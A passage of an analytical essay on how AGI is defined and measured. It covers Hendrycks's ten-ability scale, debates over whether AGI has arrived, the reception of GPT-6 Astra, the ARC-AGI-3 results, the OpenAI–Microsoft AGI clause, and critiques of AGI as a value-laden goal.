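Both models are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still used them as its examples, and full scores for newer models are hard to find. One reason may be that the method relies on human graders rather than an automatic test. The graders decide whether a system can do each listed task, using the best evidence available at the time, so two graders could reach different totals.

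The total also depends on the weights, as the authors acknowledge. Planning and drawing circles with a mouse are each worth one point. GPT-5 would score 36 out of 40 (90%) if only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, but 8 out of 30 (27%) if only the three kinds of memory counted.

Adding up the scores is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. Taken literally, this would make the total the lowest of the ten scores, and both models would get zero. They concede that a system could score 90% overall, with zero for memory storage, and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores and not just the total.

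But anyone who accepts the list of ten abilities has to agree that GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4, whatever weights they use, because it scored at least as high on all ten and higher on seven. (Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments, but it happens easily across ten abilities that people care about.) So the scale can show that AI is getting closer to AGI without showing how far it has to go. It is less help to a developer deciding whether to spend next year on memory or on vision, because that choice depends on the weights.

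It is also hard to decide what counts as having an ability. Models compensate for their lack of long-term memory by holding very large amounts of text in working memory, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they hide real weaknesses. That is fair if the workaround fails, as they say it does on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But people also keep diaries and look things up, and few people would consider them less intelligent for it.

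### The case that AGI is already here

A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, yet they have general intelligence. In a *Nature* commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics at the University of California San Diego emphasize this kind of comparison and answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

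They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. No individual human can do all of these tasks, so they argue that it would be unfair to require a machine to know everything, never make mistakes or think the way people do. They also deny that there is an exact threshold, though people can recognize clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't.

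We judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. Johnson, who summarized the argument for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any humans reach the third.

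They answer a long list of objections, several of which philosophers took up in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

- **Language models don't form their own goals.** Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. The Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately but only when someone asked, would still be intelligent.
- **They have no bodies.** Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and was no less intelligent for it.
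- **They need far more data than a child does.** A chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took a single year.

The reply about the oracle is plausible for intelligence in general. But OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the oracle would not be AGI by the definition of the company that made many of these models. The philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about bodies. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the ability to do physical tasks as an anthropocentric requirement. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

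The reply about chess is the least successful. It assumes that intelligence is the skill someone ends up with. By Chollet's definition, the player who needed only one year is more intelligent, if the two started with the same knowledge and practiced equally hard. Chen and colleagues have shown only that the objection relies on a different definition from theirs, not that it is wrong.

### Does it matter how the machine does it?

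Some critics reject judging machines by behavior alone. In the *Daily Nous* comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a gigantic table that lists a good response to every possible typed input. A machine that looked up its answers there would pass any written test but have no intelligence. No one could build such a table, but the example shows that good answers are not the same as intelligence. Maudlin added that what we know about where an answer came from is relevant evidence, and that using it isn't bias.

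In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behavior. We do have one for language models, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimization. Establishing AGI would therefore, in Vannacci's view, require evidence of behavior that this known mechanism can't fully explain.

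Vannacci's test seems too strict. Knowing how engineers trained a model doesn't tell us much about how it solves a particular problem, and Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, says "we do not understand why we were successful". More importantly, an explanation in terms of mechanism can't by itself rule out intelligence, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the human brain completely. Oddly, the test would also let engineers disqualify a machine by coming to understand it better.

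Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say it originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that later writers replaced this with success on benchmarks or at paid work. But Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about usefulness in industrial and military operations, and Legg and Hutter's measure, which the three cite as a model of the original meaning, takes account only of behavior.

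Their factual argument is better. They think high test scores are a poor guide to how models perform in new conditions, partly because developers train models on material that resembles the tests. In one experiment, language models and people often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. In medical tests, some models stayed accurate even when the testers removed key information, which suggests they had not been relying on it. These models also became unstable after small changes to the questions.

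Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because businesses can take many years to adopt even a very capable technology. Later events have also weakened their dismissal of AI's mathematical results. They wrote that models had solved some open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly by searching and recombining known techniques. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The worry about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a system that can prove a major theorem may still be overconfident when it judges a newspaper.

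### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from around the same time, he praises Alan Turing for replacing a question nobody could define, whether a machine is intelligent, with a definite test, but he offers no such test for AGI. He says the model that crosses the line might be the previous one, Astra or the next one, but that somewhere in there "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

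On September 6 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplied the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He also promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He cited the popularity of AI agents then, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus complained within hours of the September post that it gave "no evidence and no definitions".

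The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, looked for evidence to support these claims. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test.

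The results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried some of the other tests on Astra, and the only evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

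The list includes ten tasks proposed by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Critics say the tasks are too demanding. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus had switched to them from the definition he helped write with Hendrycks.

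### A test that can only say no

Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of benchmarks that Chollet began. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

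The 37-point difference depends on what counts as the system. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model. But human players remember why they made their last move, so a setup that preserves a model's reasoning may be a fairer comparison with people.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to go on separating people from machines. It says that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works. (Efficiency in money or energy is another matter. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000.)

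ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had warned from the start that solving them would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that people could be confident AGI had not arrived while the benchmark remained unsolved, but that solving it would not mean AGI had arrived.

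Tests of this kind are useful because each one that an AI system passes removes a reason for denying that AGI has been reached. But passing them never establishes that it has, and test designers can always write another. Forrester sees this as moving the goalposts. That criticism doesn't quite fit ARC Prize, which announced the limits of its test before anyone had passed it, but it does raise the question of what would show that AGI had been reached.

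Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, defining it as software that acts autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It now says that AGI is here but "barely competent". Astra wrote its own software to solve the ARC games and learned as it played, but lost what it had learned when the run ended. Collaboration remains weak.

Forrester was right to publish its criteria in advance, but the first of its four stages of AGI is hard to reconcile with its own definition, which calls for software that acts autonomously across domains. A system at that stage carries out related tasks over several days, notices gaps in its own knowledge and corrects itself as it goes, but only within a specific domain and under close supervision.

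### When AGI was a contract term

For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to know what would count as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in their agreement. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but lawyers could dispute much about that phrase, including whether a system must actually do the work or only be capable of it.

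In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a firmer criterion. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. A sum of money is far easier to check than a definition of intelligence, although people could still dispute whether a system is "able to generate" that much.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A company could also build a system that matched any human at any mental task and make little money from it because rivals were selling similar systems cheaply.

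In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Outsiders were needed because both companies had a financial stake in the verdict. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI had been achieved.

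A panel can deal with a conflict of interest, but its members still need a standard for deciding whether AGI has been reached. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead. When Brockman announced the AGI era in September, the announcement no longer affected what either company owed the other.

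The companies tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on calendar dates, which don't require anyone to recognize AGI. This doesn't prove that nobody could write a workable definition. The companies may have just wanted predictable payments, which they couldn't have while a large sum depended on a scientific judgment.

### Does a goal need a finish line?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in May 2025 that declarations of AGI should not trigger anything. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war immediately. They think neither is true of AGI.

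Nobody will be able to observe its arrival, they argue, because every kind of definition fails in its own way:

- Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the world and not the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people.
- Definitions based on what happens inside the machine, such as real understanding, are very hard to check.
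- Definitions based on test performance encourage developers to train for the tests.

They imagine a more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model of the time that could search the web and use software. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and play at a superhuman level. Such a system might satisfy several definitions of AGI but would probably fail at many real jobs.

The effects won't be immediate either, in their view, because businesses and governments took decades to make full use of electricity and computers. They therefore call a company's declaration of AGI "not actionable" and say it has no implications for businesses or policymakers. This was an exaggeration when they wrote it, since Microsoft then stood to lose a great deal from a declaration. The aftermath of Huang's post fits their view better. The market didn't care, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO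 Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). But investors may not have believed Huang, in which case their indifference is little evidence of how they would react to AGI itself.

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that many useful goals have no sharp threshold. A government that wants to end poverty has to draw the poverty line somewhere, and nothing sudden happens to a household whose income rises a dollar above it. The line still helps the government see whether its policies are working. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but people can recognize clear cases.

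This reply defends AGI as a goal but not as a milestone, and Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly criticizing its use as a milestone. A researcher can work towards more general systems without knowing what would count as AGI, but a contract that transfers billions of dollars when AGI is reached must define that point exactly. The reply also works only where people broadly agree on what counts as closer. Almost everyone would agree that a household with more money is further from poverty. There is similar agreement about AGI when a new model is better at everything, as GPT-5 was by Hendrycks's list, but not when one model gains in memory and its rival gains in vision.

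Kapoor and Narayanan allow that one development, AI that can improve itself without human help, might bring a sudden change, and they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so either could arrive long before the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from self-improving AI, which they call "recursive AI", and from AI that can design a pandemic virus or carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that policymakers track much the same abilities instead of AGI.

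### Facts and definitions

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone accepts the same facts. Forrester observed that what Astra learned in the ARC games disappeared at the end of the run. On Hendrycks's scale, a system that retains nothing can't score above 90%, so it isn't AGI. Forrester considers learning within a single run just barely enough. Chen and colleagues had already declared earlier models generally intelligent when the best of them scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks's scale.

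Forecasts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a forecaster doesn't expect AI to outperform leading professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation until 2050. The forecaster could consistently agree with Chen and colleagues, who thought AGI had arrived by February 2026, even though the two views seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues require only the kind of competence that an individual person has, while one occupation in which AI lagged would be enough to delay the forecaster's milestone by years.

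Other disagreements are about facts. Chen and colleagues infer general competence from expert-level results in several fields, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect performance to collapse in conditions the tests don't cover. Researchers could investigate this by giving models unfamiliar work that no benchmark covers and measuring how often they fail and whether they detect their failures. How soon AI will master the last few occupations is also a factual question, but the only way to answer it is to wait.

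Most of the disagreement about whether AGI has already arrived seems to be about definitions. Marcus and Brockman could probably agree on nearly all of Astra's test results, but they would be more likely to disagree about how well it would perform over a month in a job it wasn't trained for.

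## What choices about values does the goal of AGI leave unstated?

Some disagreements about how to define AGI are disagreements about which abilities are worth having. Doctors have a similar problem with the word "health". If a hearing test shows that a 75-year-old man has lost most of his high-frequency hearing, two doctors could accept the result and still disagree about whether he is healthy. One might say he is, because most men his age hear about as badly, while the other might say he isn't, because he can no longer follow a conversation at dinner.

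A concept is value-laden if nobody can apply it without judging what is good or important. The World Health Organization's definition of health, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* quotes as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", is openly value-laden because nobody could check whether a patient had reached that state without some view of what makes a life go well. The concept still isn't arbitrary, because a doctor who said that a deaf patient could hear perfectly would be wrong whatever the doctor's values.

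Some philosophers think they can define health without values. *Health and Disease between Naturalism and Normativism* traces the modern debate to Christopher Boorse, who proposed a statistical theory in the 1970s. Roughly, a person has a disease if some part of the body does its normal job less well than is typical for people of the same age and sex. By that standard the man is probably healthy, but a doctor who accepts Boorse's theory still has to decide whether to offer him a hearing aid. Kingma (2017), in *Disease as scientific and as value-laden concept*, notes that people want definitions of health partly to settle what medicine should cover and who should get care, which statistics alone can't do.

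### The choices inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that intelligence is value-laden in the same way. Calling people intelligent describes what they can do and implies that these abilities are good to have. Calling a system AGI does the same. Anyone who adopts AGI as a goal has also judged that it is worth building.

The point about building is stronger than the point about intelligence. A psychologist could answer the point about intelligence much as Boorse would, by treating general intelligence as only a statistical pattern in test scores. But a value-free measure isn't enough to decide what to aim for. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's magnitude without judging whether earthquakes are good, and the measurement alone is no reason to want a larger one.

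Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart look in published definitions of AGI for choices that the evidence didn't force. One is whether to count physical tasks. Morris and colleagues leave them out without explaining why. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that requires them, in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues may have thought that robotics would delay the rest of AI. But a developer could reach all of their levels without building anything that can lift a patient out of bed.

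Another choice is whether to treat intelligence as a property of individuals or of groups. Most benchmarks test one system working alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compares machines with "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity", which includes what people achieve through companies, universities and gossip. If researchers mainly tested how well systems work with others, they would presumably spend their money differently.

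Definitions also differ in whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worthwhile. For Legg and Hutter it doesn't, so a machine that efficiently turned the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart worry that this view leads to machines that can't question their designers' aims. The definition probably matters less than they suggest, because a developer can define intelligence as skill at reaching goals and still train a model to refuse some goals, as chatbot developers do with requests for help making weapons.

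The goal of AGI leaves unstated which tasks matter most. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They acknowledged that those models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to the facts, so their claim implies that these abilities are less important than, say, translation and writing code, but they didn't explain why.

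Even a scale intended only to help people communicate can favor one future over others. Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on the levels of driving automation that engineers use for cars. That scale doesn't measure improvements such as better bus service, and its critics say it promotes a single vision of transport, in which cars gradually become self-driving.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think that value choices are unavoidable and that reasonable people will make them differently. They don't regard any of this as a flaw in itself, but they object that researchers often present these choices as technical ones.

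### What happens to unpaid care

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out that OpenAI's charter treats other kinds of work as less valuable by defining AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". Care within families, for example, could be undervalued as a result.

Suppose a developer takes the charter literally and measures the value of work by what people pay for it. In one town, clerks spend 100,000 hours a year on medical billing, at $25 an hour. Adult children spend a million unpaid hours a year looking after their elderly parents. The developer values the billing at $2.5 million and the care at zero. If the families paid one another $15 an hour to look after each other's parents, the developer would value the care at $15 million, though the parents would be no better looked after.

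The developer then has to choose tasks to work on, and starts with billing, because care is at the bottom of the list.

Developers also choose what training data to collect. Billing clerks work on computers, so their employers have millions of records to sell, but a daughter who notices that her father is eating less because his dentures hurt leaves no record. To learn from her, a developer would have to send people to observe families at home, with their permission. That is expensive, and there is no reason to do it if her work is valued at zero.

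Finally, the developer needs a measure of success, and chooses the share of paid work that the system can do better than people. A system that let the daughter sleep through the night would not raise this share, however useful it was.

After the first step, none of these decisions looks like a judgment about care. An engineer choosing between two sets of billing records has no reason to think about the daughter.

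"Economically valuable" work can arguably include unpaid work. Economists sometimes value housework at what it would cost to hire someone to do it, and on that basis care would be at the top of the developer's list. This is a reasonable reading of the charter, but it requires someone to notice the problem and choose a price. On the other hand, families may be better off left out. Many people don't want a machine to outperform them at looking after their father, and a zero weight gives developers no reason to try. That may be right, but it is a value judgment that the charter doesn't contain.

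OpenAI's mission is broader than its definition of AGI, since "all of humanity" includes carers and their parents. But the definition determines which abilities a developer should count, and the promise of benefit leaves open which benefits should come first.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart are also among the sixteen authors of the 2025 paper that urges researchers to stop treating AGI as a north-star goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Three are fairly simple:

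- **Illusion of consensus.** People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, so they don't discuss it. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an essay by one of the sixteen, gives the example of an interview that the journalist Ezra Klein did with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. AGI started out as something that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, "but better". It then became merely very capable AI, and changed several more times before they settled on systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio remarks that this could describe a calculator.
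- **Supercharging bad science.** When a goal is vague, almost any result can count as progress towards it, and researchers don't have to say what would prove them wrong. One team took a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Salvaggio compares this kind of reasoning to concluding, from a bridge that bears weight, that bridges understand gravity.
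- **Normalized exclusion.** Developers choose goals that will affect nearly everyone without consulting most of those people, or experts in other fields. The promise of a machine that is expert in everything makes human experts seem less necessary. Salvaggio notes that labor unions have had little say about AGI, although most people who want to build it expect it to transform work.

The other three explain more about how values go unstated.

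**Presuming value-neutrality** means presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical judgments. People usually leave technical questions to engineers, so a value choice that looks technical may never be debated in public. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. That measure does depend on a choice of how much each environment counts, and changing those weights can reverse the ranking of two agents. But the example is a little unfair, because Legg and Hutter defended their weights openly and were proposing a measure, not a social goal. The mistake is more dangerous when a developer takes a high score on such a measure as proof that a system is worth having. OpenAI's charter is a better example of avoiding the mistake, because it at least states its criterion, economic value.

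Salvaggio thinks that research on alignment often makes the same mistake. Asking how to align AI with "human values" suggests that there is one set of values for engineers to find, when people have always disagreed about values. For instance, a hospital with too few beds may have to choose between the sickest patients and those most likely to recover. A model could predict who will recover, but even with better predictions, the hospital would still have to decide which group to put first.

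In a **goal lottery**, researchers adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without good enough reasons to think it worthwhile. The name recalls Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", her argument that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, revived in the 2010s largely because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that incentives explain the appeal of definitions like OpenAI's. A company that sells AI to businesses will naturally aim for AI that can do paid work, whether or not that is the best goal for anyone else. They suspect incentives also explain why researchers chase top benchmark scores, since a record score brings attention and money even if it is a poor guide to how useful the model would be.

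But a lucky or profitable goal may still be a good one. Deep learning owed much to available hardware, and it has worked extremely well. The paper also describes how deep learning suffered from bad luck. Researchers neglected it for decades, while companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. Both cases suggest that a goal's popularity is weak evidence of its merit, and that a field should keep some unpopular approaches alive. This is a good argument for variety, but it would apply to any dominant goal, not only AGI.

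Developers who expect a system to be useful for everything can put off deciding what it is for, how reliable it needs to be, and what they mean by "general". This is **generality debt**, named after "technical debt", a programmer's term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general", including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and its ability to cope with data unlike its training data. A model might improve in one of these ways and not in the others, so engineers asked for "more generality" need to know which kind is meant.

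Vagueness about purpose also makes testing harder. A manufacturer can test a ladder with the weights people will put on it, but no one can list the normal operating conditions of a system advertised for every environment. Salvaggio sees the same pattern in policy when experts support using more energy now, hoping that AGI will later explain how to solve the climate crisis.

Generality debt isn't always a mistake, just as borrowing to buy a house can be sensible. It becomes a problem if the postponed decisions get harder to make, or if someone makes them by default in the meantime. For example, by buying billing records, the imaginary developer treated care as unimportant without ever deciding that it was.

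All six traps seem real, but it is less clear how much the goal of AGI contributes to them, because most of the paper's evidence concerns AI research in general. One of its examples of exclusion is photo software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas. That mistake did not depend on a theory of general intelligence, and abandoning AGI as a goal would not have prevented it. Talk of AGI plausibly makes some of the traps worse, especially generality debt, which depends on the promise of a general system, but the paper argues for this effect without measuring it.

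### Would a better definition help?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer dropping AGI as a goal to keeping it with a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, which makes the illusion of consensus less likely, but they give three reasons why they would still drop the goal.

Their first reason is that the reply conflicts with their call for many specific goals. People usually embrace AGI because they want one grand vision for the field, and a better definition would leave that vision in place. This argument won't persuade someone who wants a grand vision. It also doesn't apply to a more modest defender, who thinks AGI should be one goal among several, alongside separate goals for medical imaging and weather forecasting.

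Their second reason is that the word feeds hype however carefully anyone defines it. They may well be right, but the hype would probably continue even if researchers gave up the word. Hanna and Bender, much harsher critics of AGI, observe that "AI" itself used to inspire the same awe, before marketers overused it. Companies could say "superintelligence" instead of "AGI", and some already do.

Their third reason is that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as contested as AGI, but nobody could mistake it for a technical specification, so it prompts the debate about values that the goal of AGI tends to hide.

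The strongest case against relying on a better definition comes from OpenAI and Microsoft's reported profit criterion, which the paper uses to make a different point. The criterion was more exact than the charter, but it took even less account of things that people value and don't pay for. A precise definition can remove the illusion of consensus and prevent some of the bad science, but it can't make a goal worthwhile or bring anyone else into the discussion. The rebuttals therefore show that definitions aren't enough, but not that it would be bad for some researchers to work on a well-defined AGI.

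A different objection is that people have always acted on contested ideas. They disagree about what justice is, for example, yet reformers with very different views have agreed that courts shouldn't convict people on the basis of torture. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept much of this and say that contested topics aren't inherently a problem. They cite research that treats privacy as an "essentially contested concept", which is useful partly because people keep arguing about it and so adapt it to new technology.

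That concession makes their position more moderate than their paper's title. If contested ideas can guide action, AGI must have some other problem. Perhaps it is that everyone knows justice is a matter of values, while a laboratory that announces progress towards AGI seems to be reporting a measurement. Voters, judges and protesters argue about justice in public, and court rulings can be appealed, but a carer has no obvious way to challenge the choice of tasks used to measure AGI. People also agree less about whether AGI is desirable. Nearly everyone who disagrees about what justice is still wants more of it, while some people who understand perfectly well what AGI is would rather nobody built it.

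### What AI researchers said they wanted

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that, given two options, 77% of respondents prioritized "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% prioritized "the direct pursuit of AGI". Salvaggio takes this as a sign that most experts would prefer better-defined goals.

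The wording doesn't support that conclusion. An acceptable balance of risks and benefits is neither a well-defined goal nor an alternative to AGI. Hardly anyone favors unacceptable risks, and someone who wants to build AGI safely could choose either answer. The result does suggest that few respondents wanted to put AGI ahead of safety and usefulness.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the results reflect university researchers more than the companies trying to build AGI. Just over half of the respondents were in North America. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warned that this group was self-selected, and the group that answered on AGI may have been similarly small and unusual.

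Other answers show that the respondents weren't hostile to AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which would be a practical reason to prefer working on something else. Progress in 2026 may have changed some of their minds about scaling. In an answer that bears more directly on values, 82% wanted AGI to be under public control if private companies developed it.

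Researchers can also expect AGI without making it their goal. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers said AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but only 29% favored developing AI as quickly as possible.

### Does talk of AGI serve those who want money and power?

Sincere people could fall into all six traps. Some critics go further and claim that talk of AGI mainly serves people who want money and power. In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that the promise of endless abundance helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions from investors and taxpayers. They argue that it also helps executives resist regulation, and cite a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, though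 the Senate later rejected it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will eventually solve every problem, it seems to deserve priority over any particular solution. If it always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger models, which favors the few companies that already control the necessary data and computing power. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military program of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars pursuing general advances in AI and fell short of its aims.

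There is good evidence that people who declare that AGI has been achieved often stand to gain from it. Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, and OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft would have rewarded OpenAI for declaring AGI early.

But a claim can be profitable and true. A drug company makes money by saying that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work. The word "mainly" also needs more support than the critics give it, because many people seem to have believed in AGI when there was little money in it, including Goertzel and Legg when they named it. Nor do many AI researchers put this concern first. O’Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 and asked for the one thing that worried them most. About 5% of the answers were about hype and 4% about the concentration of power, compared with 11% about malicious use. (Someone could share the critics' concern and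 still name a different one.)

Part of the critics' case also depends on AI being much weaker than its developers say, and later results have weakened that part. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as good only at predicting words from other words, and give autonomous science as an example of what people wrongly expect from them. The AI Now Institute cites scholars who argue that large models can only reflect and remix what humans have already created. It also dismisses FrontierMath as a test of a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest level, and another OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was precisely stated but had no existing solution for a model to remix.

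So AGI is no longer plausibly just a story told to sell weak products. But some of the critics' argument would still stand even if AI is as capable as its developers say, or soon will be.

The AI Now Institute objects to a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't organized to solve climate change anyway and AGI has a better chance. This bet has become more reasonable as AI has become more capable, since a model that can prove theorems might also help design a cheaper reactor or battery. But Schmidt's argument assumes that the obstacle is a lack of coordination. Someone would still have to pay for the reactors and persuade a town to accept one, and a better design may not make that easier for people who can't coordinate now.

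The argument about power gets stronger as AI improves, because a system that could do most paid work better than people would give its owner far more influence over people's working lives than a weak chatbot does. The AI Now Institute says that if anyone achieved AGI, power would become even more concentrated in the companies that control the data and computing.

Good performance also wouldn't settle who should decide how to use an AI system. The institute describes nurses who want a say in how AI enters patient care. Suppose a hospital buys a system that does all its paperwork perfectly and saves every nurse two hours a day. The hospital could let the nurses spend those hours with patients or employ fewer nurses, and the system's benchmark scores would be the same either way.

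## Can general capability be built first and its purpose decided later?

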